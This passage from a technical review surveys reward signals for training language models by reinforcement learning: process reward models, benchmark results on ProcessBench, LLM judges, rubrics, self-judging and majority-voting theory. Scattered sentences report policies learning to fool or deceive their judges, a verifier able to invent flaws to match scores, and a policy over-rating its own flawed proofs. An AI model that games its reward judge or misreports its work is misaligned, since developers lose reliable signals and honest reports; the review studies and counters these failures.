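Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human marks with rollouts. For each step, a model called the completer continues the solution $N$ times, and a program compares the resulting answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The step then gets one of two labels:

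$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_i = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a^*]$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Both labels measure value. On 160 GSM8K steps marked by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because each one adds a chance of reaching the right answer after a bad step.

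The method needs no human step labels, but it does need the correct answer to every training problem. It also takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations for each step of a ten-step solution requires 80 extra generations, and Yuan and colleagues report that the method takes 38.8 times as much compute as training an outcome reward model.

The evidence is mixed on whether these labels match human ones. Wang and colleagues found that their PRM chose better MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K, but their dataset was four times larger and its solutions were more like the test solutions, since PRM800K's came from GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error. Math-Shepherd's PRM averaged 31.5 there, and a PRM trained on the human labels averaged 56.5. They attribute this to the rollout labels, which depend on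 the completer's abilities. A faulty step is labelled good whenever the completer still reaches the right answer. The two PRMs also started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Yuan and colleagues dispense with step labels altogether. Their implicit PRM starts as two copies of a language model. One, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\theta$, trains on whole solutions marked right or wrong, so that the ratio of the two probabilities rises for right solutions and falls for wrong ones. The reward for step $y_t$ is the same ratio computed on that step alone:

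$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a step gets a reward of $0.05 \ln 2 \approx 0.035$ if the trained copy assigns it twice the probability that the reference does, and −0.035 if it assigns half.

Adding up these step rewards provably gives a kind of average of the outcome reward over possible continuations, which lies between the average that soft labels estimate and the maximum that hard labels estimate. But the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it shows only that the step rewards agree with the learned outcome reward, which may itself be wrong.

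The practical results are better evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a process reward model on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. It chose better MATH-500 solutions than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. Training still required the correct answers to the problems.

In this literature, "without process labels" usually means without step labels, and the methods still use known final answers. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), *FreePRM* (2025) derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to think through a solution and predict whether its outcome is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction, but the model also gets better at checking steps as a by-product. Provisional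 labels can be poor. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on them scored very low on ProcessBench, and the strongest PRM in the comparison had used large-scale step supervision.

A program can also create the errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification, in which software checks the logic, to build faulty chains of reasoning whose first error is known in advance. People don't have to find the error, but the method only works for reasoning that can be written in a form the software can check.

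Other researchers changed how a PRM arrives at its score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output only a score, from generative PRMs, which write an analysis first. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the generative PRM that PRISM combined with self-certainty. For each step, the model writes out its reasoning and uses code to verify the step before giving a verdict. It is more accurate when it uses more computation for checking, but writing the analysis makes it slower than a PRM that reads the solution once.

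Generative PRMs need examples of good analysis to learn from. For GPRM, Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into solutions and had a stronger model write an analysis of each step. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult, human-labeled cases from PRM800K. Nearly all of these PRMs therefore need labels for training, though not for scoring new problems.

### From step scores to one score

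Choosing among solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. GRPO also requires this when it gives a whole rollout a single advantage. The table shows four common rules for combining the scores, applied to two invented solutions.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.95, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
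| Last step | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The first solution has one step that is probably wrong. Scoring by the minimum or the product ranks it below the second solution, while scoring by the mean or the last step ranks it above. When scores are averaged, three good steps can outweigh a bad one, which defeats much of the purpose of scoring each step.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product for this reason, though they note that it slightly penalises solutions with more steps. If each score is a value, which estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly, the last score is the natural choice. Multiplying values makes little sense because it counts the same doubt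 repeatedly. A solution with a steady 50% chance of success would get 0.06 after four steps.

The rules for combining step scores vary. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, as do Yuan and colleagues. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for those that output other kinds of score. The choice often makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last step's score with the product on solutions from four models, and the average results differed by at most one percentage point.

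The last-step rule seems reasonable for Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM, even though it scores correctness, because they instruct the model to count every step after an error as wrong. An early mistake should therefore also lower the final score.

### Training a PRM without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues aimed to do without the answer key as well as the step labels. Their method, uPRM, takes its training signal from a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They show this model a problem and a solution, with a plus or minus sign after each step, and record the probability it gives to each sign.

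To score the guess that the first error is at step $j$, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+ .$$

For the guess that there is no error, every step gets a plus and the first term drops out.

Suppose a solution has three steps and the plus-probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The hypothesis that the error is at step 3 has a score of $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.7 = -0.69$, and the hypothesis that there is no error has a score of $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.3 = -1.53$.

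| First error | Product of probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | −1.71 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | −0.69 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | −1.53 |

The four products add up to 1, so they are the model's probabilities for where the first error lies. The probability for step 3 is about one half.

The method described so far is an LLM judge that answers with a single symbol. uPRM is new in scoring several solutions together. It joins about 13 marked solutions into one long text and averages the score over all of them. When the model reaches the fifth solution, the first four and their proposed marks are already in its context and can serve as examples. Sensible marks on the early solutions should make sensible marks on the later ones more probable, so good guesses can reinforce each other.

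A bad set of guesses can also score high. If the first twelve solutions have a plus after every step, the model will expect only pluses in the thirteenth, whatever it contains. Gadetsky and colleagues saw high scores when every solution was marked as error-free and when every solution was marked as failing at step 1. They added a penalty that takes effect only when more than about three-quarters of the guesses in a batch are of these two kinds.

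The PRM itself is a second version of the same language model with a small network on top, which outputs the probability that each step is correct. These outputs give a distribution $p_\theta(j \mid \tau_n)$ over the position of the first error in solution $\tau_n$, in the same way as in the table. Training draws a position for each of the $N$ solutions, computes their joint score and adjusts the PRM to maximise

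$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the PRM spreads its probability over many positions, so the second term discourages it from settling on one too early. With $\gamma = 1$ the entropy fell almost to zero within 400 updates, and with $\gamma = 9$ the guesses stayed nearly uniform. The researchers chose $\gamma = 3$ from the training curves, without looking at any labels.

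The method relies mainly on scoring solutions jointly. If they were scored separately, a PRM that fitted this objective perfectly would rank the possible error positions exactly as the original model does. Joint scoring is used only in training, and the finished PRM scores one solution at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels with the same data and architecture.

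uPRM comes closer to being label-free than the other PRMs here, though labels did influence its training material. It learned from the solutions in PRM800K with the marks removed, and Lightman and colleagues had used known answers to choose those solutions. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the collection end in a correct answer. A developer in a field without answer keys could not assemble such a mixture in the same way, and Gadetsky and colleagues did not test whether it matters.

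### Finding the first error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, the scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The main measure is F1, $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ is the accuracy on error-free ones. A scorer that approves every solution gets $a = 0$ and an F1 of 0. The table gives F1 as a percentage, from experiments by Gadetsky, Zheng and Zhang and their colleagues.

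| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, plus or minus only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM, built on the same model | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
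| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, written critique | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, written critique | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Gadetsky and colleagues compare uPRM with the judge in the first row, which uses the same language model and scoring formula on one solution at a time. uPRM scores 8.5 points higher on GSM8K and 13.2 points higher on Omni-MATH. The comparison is a fair test of their training method, and it shows that a model can get better at finding errors without training on correctness labels. Its absolute performance is still modest. On Omni-MATH, uPRM found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and approved 48% of sound ones.

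The judge in this comparison had to answer with a plus or minus and could not reason in writing first, so the result does not show that PRMs are better than LLM judges in general. Zheng and colleagues had already tested the same language model with a prompt that let it write a critique, and it scored higher than uPRM on three of the four sets and 0.4 points lower on the fourth. Training without labels seems to have recovered roughly what the model could already do when it was allowed to reason in writing. uPRM is still useful because it scores all the steps in one pass, while a critique takes much longer to generate.

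Models built for long reasoning do better still. The highest score in the table belongs to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to look for the first error. It still ranked first in a comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, 12 points ahead of their own best PRM. They did not include any of that year's leading models, which would probably score higher.

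GenPRM and GPRM, the strongest PRMs in the table, also write out their reasoning before giving a score, so there is no sharp line between a PRM and a judge that reasons. Both are far smaller than today's leading models, which reduces the compute needed to score every rollout in a training run.

### Choosing among finished solutions

A PRM can also choose the best of several solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and had each PRM pick one. Averaged over MATH-500 and two harder sets, uPRM's choices were correct 60.1% of the time. Nine PRMs trained with labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. One of them, trained on the same solutions as uPRM but with human labels, scored 60.0%. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 69.1%.

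Math-Shepherd's PRM and the one trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4%, although they are 25 points apart on ProcessBench. This is probably because the test does not separate good PRMs from bad ones, rather than because the labels made no difference. The choice of solution only matters when the eight solutions include both right and wrong answers, and a scorer can often identify a wrong answer without locating the error in the reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for both solution selection and error location. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that a PRM can be useful for choosing solutions or training a policy without locating errors precisely.

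uPRM made a bigger difference with a weak policy and many more attempts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 14.6% on the same three sets with one solution per problem and 31.7% when uPRM could draw on 256. The best result came from using the step scores to guide the search while solutions were still incomplete, which beat majority voting by 6.9 points. For larger policies, voting was much harder to beat, and the guided search made results worse.

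## The case for a model as judge

The highest score on ProcessBench came from o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to find mistakes. If prompting is enough, a developer may not need to train a special scorer or collect step labels. An LLM judge can also grade answers that have no separate steps or no single correct form.

Advocates of this approach point out that judging an answer is often easier than solving the problem. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap. For example, finding an antiderivative of $xe^x$ takes a technique such as integration by parts, but checking the proposed answer $(x-1)e^x$ only requires differentiating it. A developer can widen the gap by letting the judge run code while the policy reasons without tools.

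For some tasks and models, judging an answer is no easier than producing one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. The team had to train a model to judge proofs before its judgments were good enough to train a policy.

Judges may also get better as language models do. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models that output only a number were the best among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but gained little when scaled up to 70 billion. Judges that write out their assessment improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. But the policy improves too, and Simonds and colleagues leave open whether policies will get better at fooling judges faster than judges get better at noticing.

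### Verdicts and scores

The simplest judge reads a problem and a solution and answers yes or no. The reward can be the word it produces, or the probability behind that word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the probability as

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v\in Y} q(v)}{\sum_{v\in Y} q(v) + \sum_{v\in N} q(v)},$$

where $q$ is the judge's next-token distribution, $Y$ is the set of tokens that mean yes and $N$ the set that mean no. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and the no tokens 0.2, the result is 0.75. A bare yes or no discards most of this information, because a solution at 0.55 and one at 0.95 will usually get the same verdict.

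Numerical grades have the same problem. Suppose a judge grades two solutions from 0 to 9 and spreads its probability as follows.

| Solution | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.7 |

The most likely score is 7 for both. The expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and it is higher for A. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many inconsistencies between judges' scores and their comparisons to keeping only the most likely score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the expected score as the reward in GRPO because it separates rollouts better.

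Breaking ties gives GRPO more to learn from, but only if the small differences between scores are more than noise, which they seem to be. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. On a scale of 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. The expected score favoured the better response in 72% and 69% of those ties, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. A finer scale of 1 to 99 did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which rose slightly to 20%. Across all their judges, formats and tests, the expected score beat the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons.

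### Comparing two solutions

A judge can instead read two solutions and pick the better one. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SERL* that people and language models find this easier than assigning an absolute grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the better method depends on the judge. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by ranking pairs and 88.0% by scoring each response separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3% against 76.8% for its best result with pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model cannot make good use of the second response.

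Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts takes 120 comparisons, or 15,360 for a training step with 128 problems. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, describes arranging the rollouts in a circle and having the judge compare each one only with the next. This takes 16 comparisons per problem, or 2,048 per step. Each rollout appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two scores.

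In each comparison, NVIDIA's judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, plus a ranking $s_r$ from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). When the two scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie by adding $3.5 - s_r$ to the first score and subtracting it from the second. For example, two responses that both scored 4, with a ranking of 2, get final scores of 5.5 and 2.5. This gap of 3 points is larger than the 1-point gap between scores of 4 and 3, so the ranking has a large effect when the scores are tied. NVIDIA's later report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), goes back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

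### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with a list of narrower ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria $\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}$ written for a particular prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality. The judge assesses the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward.

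*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains models to write research reports, which a judge model scores one criterion at a time. The judge receives the question, the report and the criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the program divides by 4. A report that scored 4, 2 and 0 on three equally weighted criteria would average $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$. Some criteria require a specific fact and include the supporting evidence, so the judge does not have to know it already. Others require a piece of reasoning, such as a comparison.

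Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, because a developer can see which criterion a response failed. They also allow training on tasks with no reference answer, which the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) considers the vast majority of real-world tasks. But the reward still depends on how well the judge interprets each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a failure it calls vacuous credit, in which judges give high scores to responses that lack the required information. *DEEPRUBRIC* guards against this with a prompt instruction not to reward responses for merely mentioning related topics.

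Someone also has to write the criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts had written an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, which is itself a lot of labelling. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, but rewards them for agreeing with known preferences between pairs of responses. With rubrics, people therefore often describe what a good answer contains instead of marking answers.

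### Reasoning before the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should reason before it grades. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked judges for a brief explanation before the score, which concentrated the judge's probability on fewer scores. The average spread of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039, so the expected score gave little information beyond the most likely score. When they used expected scores, judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons.

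Those were older models writing short explanations. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well the newer Qwen3 models, which can reason at length, agreed with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All but the smallest agreed with it more when they reasoned before grading. Fine-tuning on the larger model's grades made the advantage of reasoning much smaller.

Results from training policies also conflict. Liu, Yu and colleagues obtained much better policies from reasoning judges, as rated by gpt-oss-120b, though the policies had partly learned to deceive it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reasoning helped when the judge was used without further training. Among trained judges, the one that answered directly produced the better policy, with a peak rating of 961 against 803 on a scale based on head-to-head comparisons. The same study found that the most accurate judge on a fixed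 test was not always the best one to train with. Reasoning is probably worth the extra compute for an untrained judge, but the case for it is weaker when a developer can fine-tune the judge on good labels.

### The policy as its own judge

The judge can be the policy itself, a separate model, or a model fine-tuned on labels to act as a judge. Self-judging is the most ambitious option because it needs no better model and no new labels, but the judge is also most likely to share the policy's mistakes.

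Simonds and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge solutions from the copy being trained, the policy. The judge received only the question and the final answer, so the policy could not influence it with commentary, and it output "correct" or "incorrect". On simple integration problems, it accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, but the policy still improved. Some of the judge's apparent errors were mistakes by the program used to check it, which rejected correct answers written in the wrong syntax.

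They then had the model generate 9,000 practice problems, solve them and judge its own answers. The model's score on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, rose by 8 points to 43%, about level with GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so an 8-point gain is less than two problems.

Simonds and colleagues got a larger gain in a second run, in which GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen 7B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. The policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems itself. A judge can evidently help a policy that is already better at the task. Integration is a favourable case, though, because differentiating an answer is a reliable way to check it.

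*RLVP* (2026) found that even a small error rate can ruin self-judging. Its critic, the same model as the policy, checked the policy's behaviour for violations of a rule. It detected every violation that an exact program did, but about 6% of the time it reported a violation that was not there. On tasks where every rollout failed, penalties from the program trained the policy successfully in every run, while penalties from the critic had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the false alarms caused the failure, not changes in the critic during training.

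This seems to contradict the integration results, where the judge made more errors. One likely explanation is that the integration policy already solved about half of the simpler problems, so real differences between rollouts outweighed the judge's mistakes. When every rollout fails, false alarms cause much more of the variation in reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training generally tolerates errors in the reward, but the two experiments suggest that this tolerance depends on how often the policy succeeds.

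Ou and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, went further and trained the judge along with the policy. Their method, SERL, uses one model, Qwen3-8B, in both roles. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, which make six pairs, and judges each pair four times, twice in each order. A response's reward depends on how many of these comparisons it wins. Each judgment also receives a reward of +1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the overall results, and −1 if it ranks below. If response A wins ten of its twelve comparisons and B wins four, a judgment for B over A receives −1.

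SERL raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scores 62.2%. Without the reward for consistent judgments, the win rate rose only to 54.5%, so that reward accounts for most of the gain.

However, a judge that always preferred the more confident tone would be perfectly consistent without necessarily being accurate. Like majority voting, the reward reinforces the judgments the model already tends to make. AlpacaEval also uses a language model to choose the winners, and that model may share the trained judge's preferences. The other tests used GPT-4o to evaluate summaries and stories, so the results do not show that SERL would improve mathematical reasoning.

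### A trained judge of proofs

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used a model to judge proofs, which answer matching cannot grade because they have no final answer to compare. A proof is also worthless if a crucial step fails. Their judge, which they call a verifier, is given no reference solution. It writes an analysis of the proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

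The process started with human grading. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gave 0, its reward was 0.5.

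This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw it describes. The mathematicians therefore also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

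The policy then trained on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that when it assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high when the policy's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the policy's analysis highly. A policy that writes a worthless proof and gives it a perfect score gets 0. If it accurately describes the flaw instead, it gets 0.24, and a sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

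As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find and human marking slowed. The team first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up marking, then automated the process. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses with confirmed flaws supported that score, and a score of 1 if no flaw was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgment.

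The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's own scores. The model used a lot of computation at test time. For each of the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can train a policy on problems with no answer key, but building the judge required expert labels.

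### What developers report

Some AI developers now use judges to train their main models. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used Qwen3-235B, a model several times larger than the policy. NVIDIA first trained this judge to predict human helpfulness scores and preferences, then used it to improve the policy's general conversation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a number. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades responses with rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging alongside its other abilities. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Moonshot AI also has its model, Kimi K2, act as its own critic with rubrics. It keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, which ties the model's judgment to an external standard.

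These are descriptions of practice, not controlled comparisons, so they do not show how much the judges contributed. All three companies still use rules or tests for tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. They use judges to extend reinforcement learning to other work, not to replace known answers.

### Biases, blind spots and cost

Pan and colleagues list two well-documented biases of AI judges: they favour responses in a particular position, and they favour their own writing. Ou and colleagues measured the effect of position bias. When they stopped swapping the order of the responses, their judge developed a preference for the second response, and the AlpacaEval result fell from 59.9% to 54.0%. Judging each pair in both orders largely corrects this bias but requires more calls to the judge.

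Judges also tend to reward longer responses. In SERL's summarisation runs, the average output grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few updates when length was not controlled. Ou and colleagues kept it at around 600 by counting only comparisons between responses of similar length and giving more credit to shorter winners. NVIDIA found that the policy's reasoning grew longer even though the judge read only the final answer, presumably because more thinking produced better answers. A bonus for responses shorter than the others in their group cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

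The wording of the judge's instructions can matter just as much. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and the policy learned to fool the judge under three of them. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the wording than the 7B judge, which supports the view that better models need less careful prompting.

A model's leniency towards its own work is harder to fix using that model alone. Shao and colleagues reduced it by rewarding honest self-assessment, but they needed a separately trained verifier to judge whether the assessments were honest.

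A judge may also miss errors because the problem is too hard for it. Qwen2.5-14B's critiques on ProcessBench, for example, were far less reliable on the hardest problems than on grade-school ones. Repeated analysis, which Shao and colleagues relied on, helps only if the judge sometimes detects the flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead has several leading models grade each criterion, keeps the median, and trains a smaller judge on the results. Taking the median corrects an error made by one model, but not an error that most of them share.

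The cost of using a model as judge varies widely. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train their policies and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Simonds and colleagues stopped their GPT-4o run because of the price of the calls, although the policy was still improving. By contrast, *Autorubric* reports a total judging cost of about $12 for 50 training steps, using a small commercial model on about 320 prompts.

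## The case for checks outside the model

Confidence scores, judges and most step scorers take the reward from a language model, so the reward is only as good as that model's assessment. He and colleagues argue that this sets a hard limit when the model is the policy itself. They call a reward intrinsic if it comes solely from the policy, as token confidence and majority votes do, and external if it comes from a mechanism that does not depend on the policy's internal state, such as a compiler. In their view, intrinsic rewards can only amplify the policy's existing preferences, and lasting progress needs external rewards.

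### Why majority voting sharpens

The argument starts from a standard training objective, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a fixed reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

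The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the probability, its odds grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. A majority answer with a share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, and the update raises them to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. If each updated policy becomes the new reference, the next two updates raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93. The calculation is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts with a share of 0.30, two updates reduce that share to 0.08.

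The share keeps growing only if the reference is reset to the current policy each time. With the reference fixed at the starting model, the share in this example would settle at 0.64. A fixed reference offers little protection in practice, because developers use much smaller penalties. He et al. tried $\beta = 0.005$, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, and used no penalty in most of their runs. Real training takes only a small step towards the optimum at each update, so the share rises gradually.

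He et al. prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share. The full proof needs a stricter version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to its optimum. Otherwise, the share could rise from 0.60 to 0.65 to 0.675, with each increase half the previous one, and never pass 0.70.

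The team checked the assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answer stayed the same on all four, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 updates. But their main experiments used only eight rollouts. An answer with a 13% share turns up about once in eight rollouts, so on problems like these the majority answer could easily change from one update to the next.

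The extension to confidence rewards is less certain. He and colleagues give a proof sketch for rewards that always score a more probable solution higher, which creates the same feedback loop. Sequence probability meets this condition, but average log-probability can score a long solution above a shorter, more probable one because it divides by length. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty. The formal result therefore applies to majority voting, and the claim that every intrinsic reward sharpens the policy rests mainly on experiments.

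### What happened on single problems

In one of those experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time for 100 passes each, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives by always picking the most likely next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but the correctness of its answer did not change.

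The two corrections were possible because the highest-reward rollout can give a different answer from greedy decoding. On both problems that rollout was usually correct, so rewarding it moved the model away from its wrong greedy answer.

The next experiment complicates the argument. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Every copy learned from wrong solutions, yet its greedy answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the earlier test. The model was evidently close to solving them already, and a general increase in confidence may have been enough to correct its answers. The result shows that rewarding wrong solutions to one problem need not harm the model's answers to another, but it is not evidence that the model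 learned anything from the wrong solutions.

A larger version of the test used 32 problems from DAPO-17k. The team sampled 64 answers to each and kept problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 updates, none of the majority answers matched the true ones, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. These are full benchmarks, so this result is stronger evidence than the one from two hand-picked problems.

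The theorem treats each problem as if it had its own policy, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models the effect of this sharing. An update on one problem can make the model more confident in whatever it already prefers on other problems, which helps where those preferences are right. It can also do harm by pushing the model towards the same answer on every problem. The helpful effect would explain the improvement on unseen problems. Ding tested the theory in simulations and on a small Transformer that compared sums of digits, but not on a pretrained language model.

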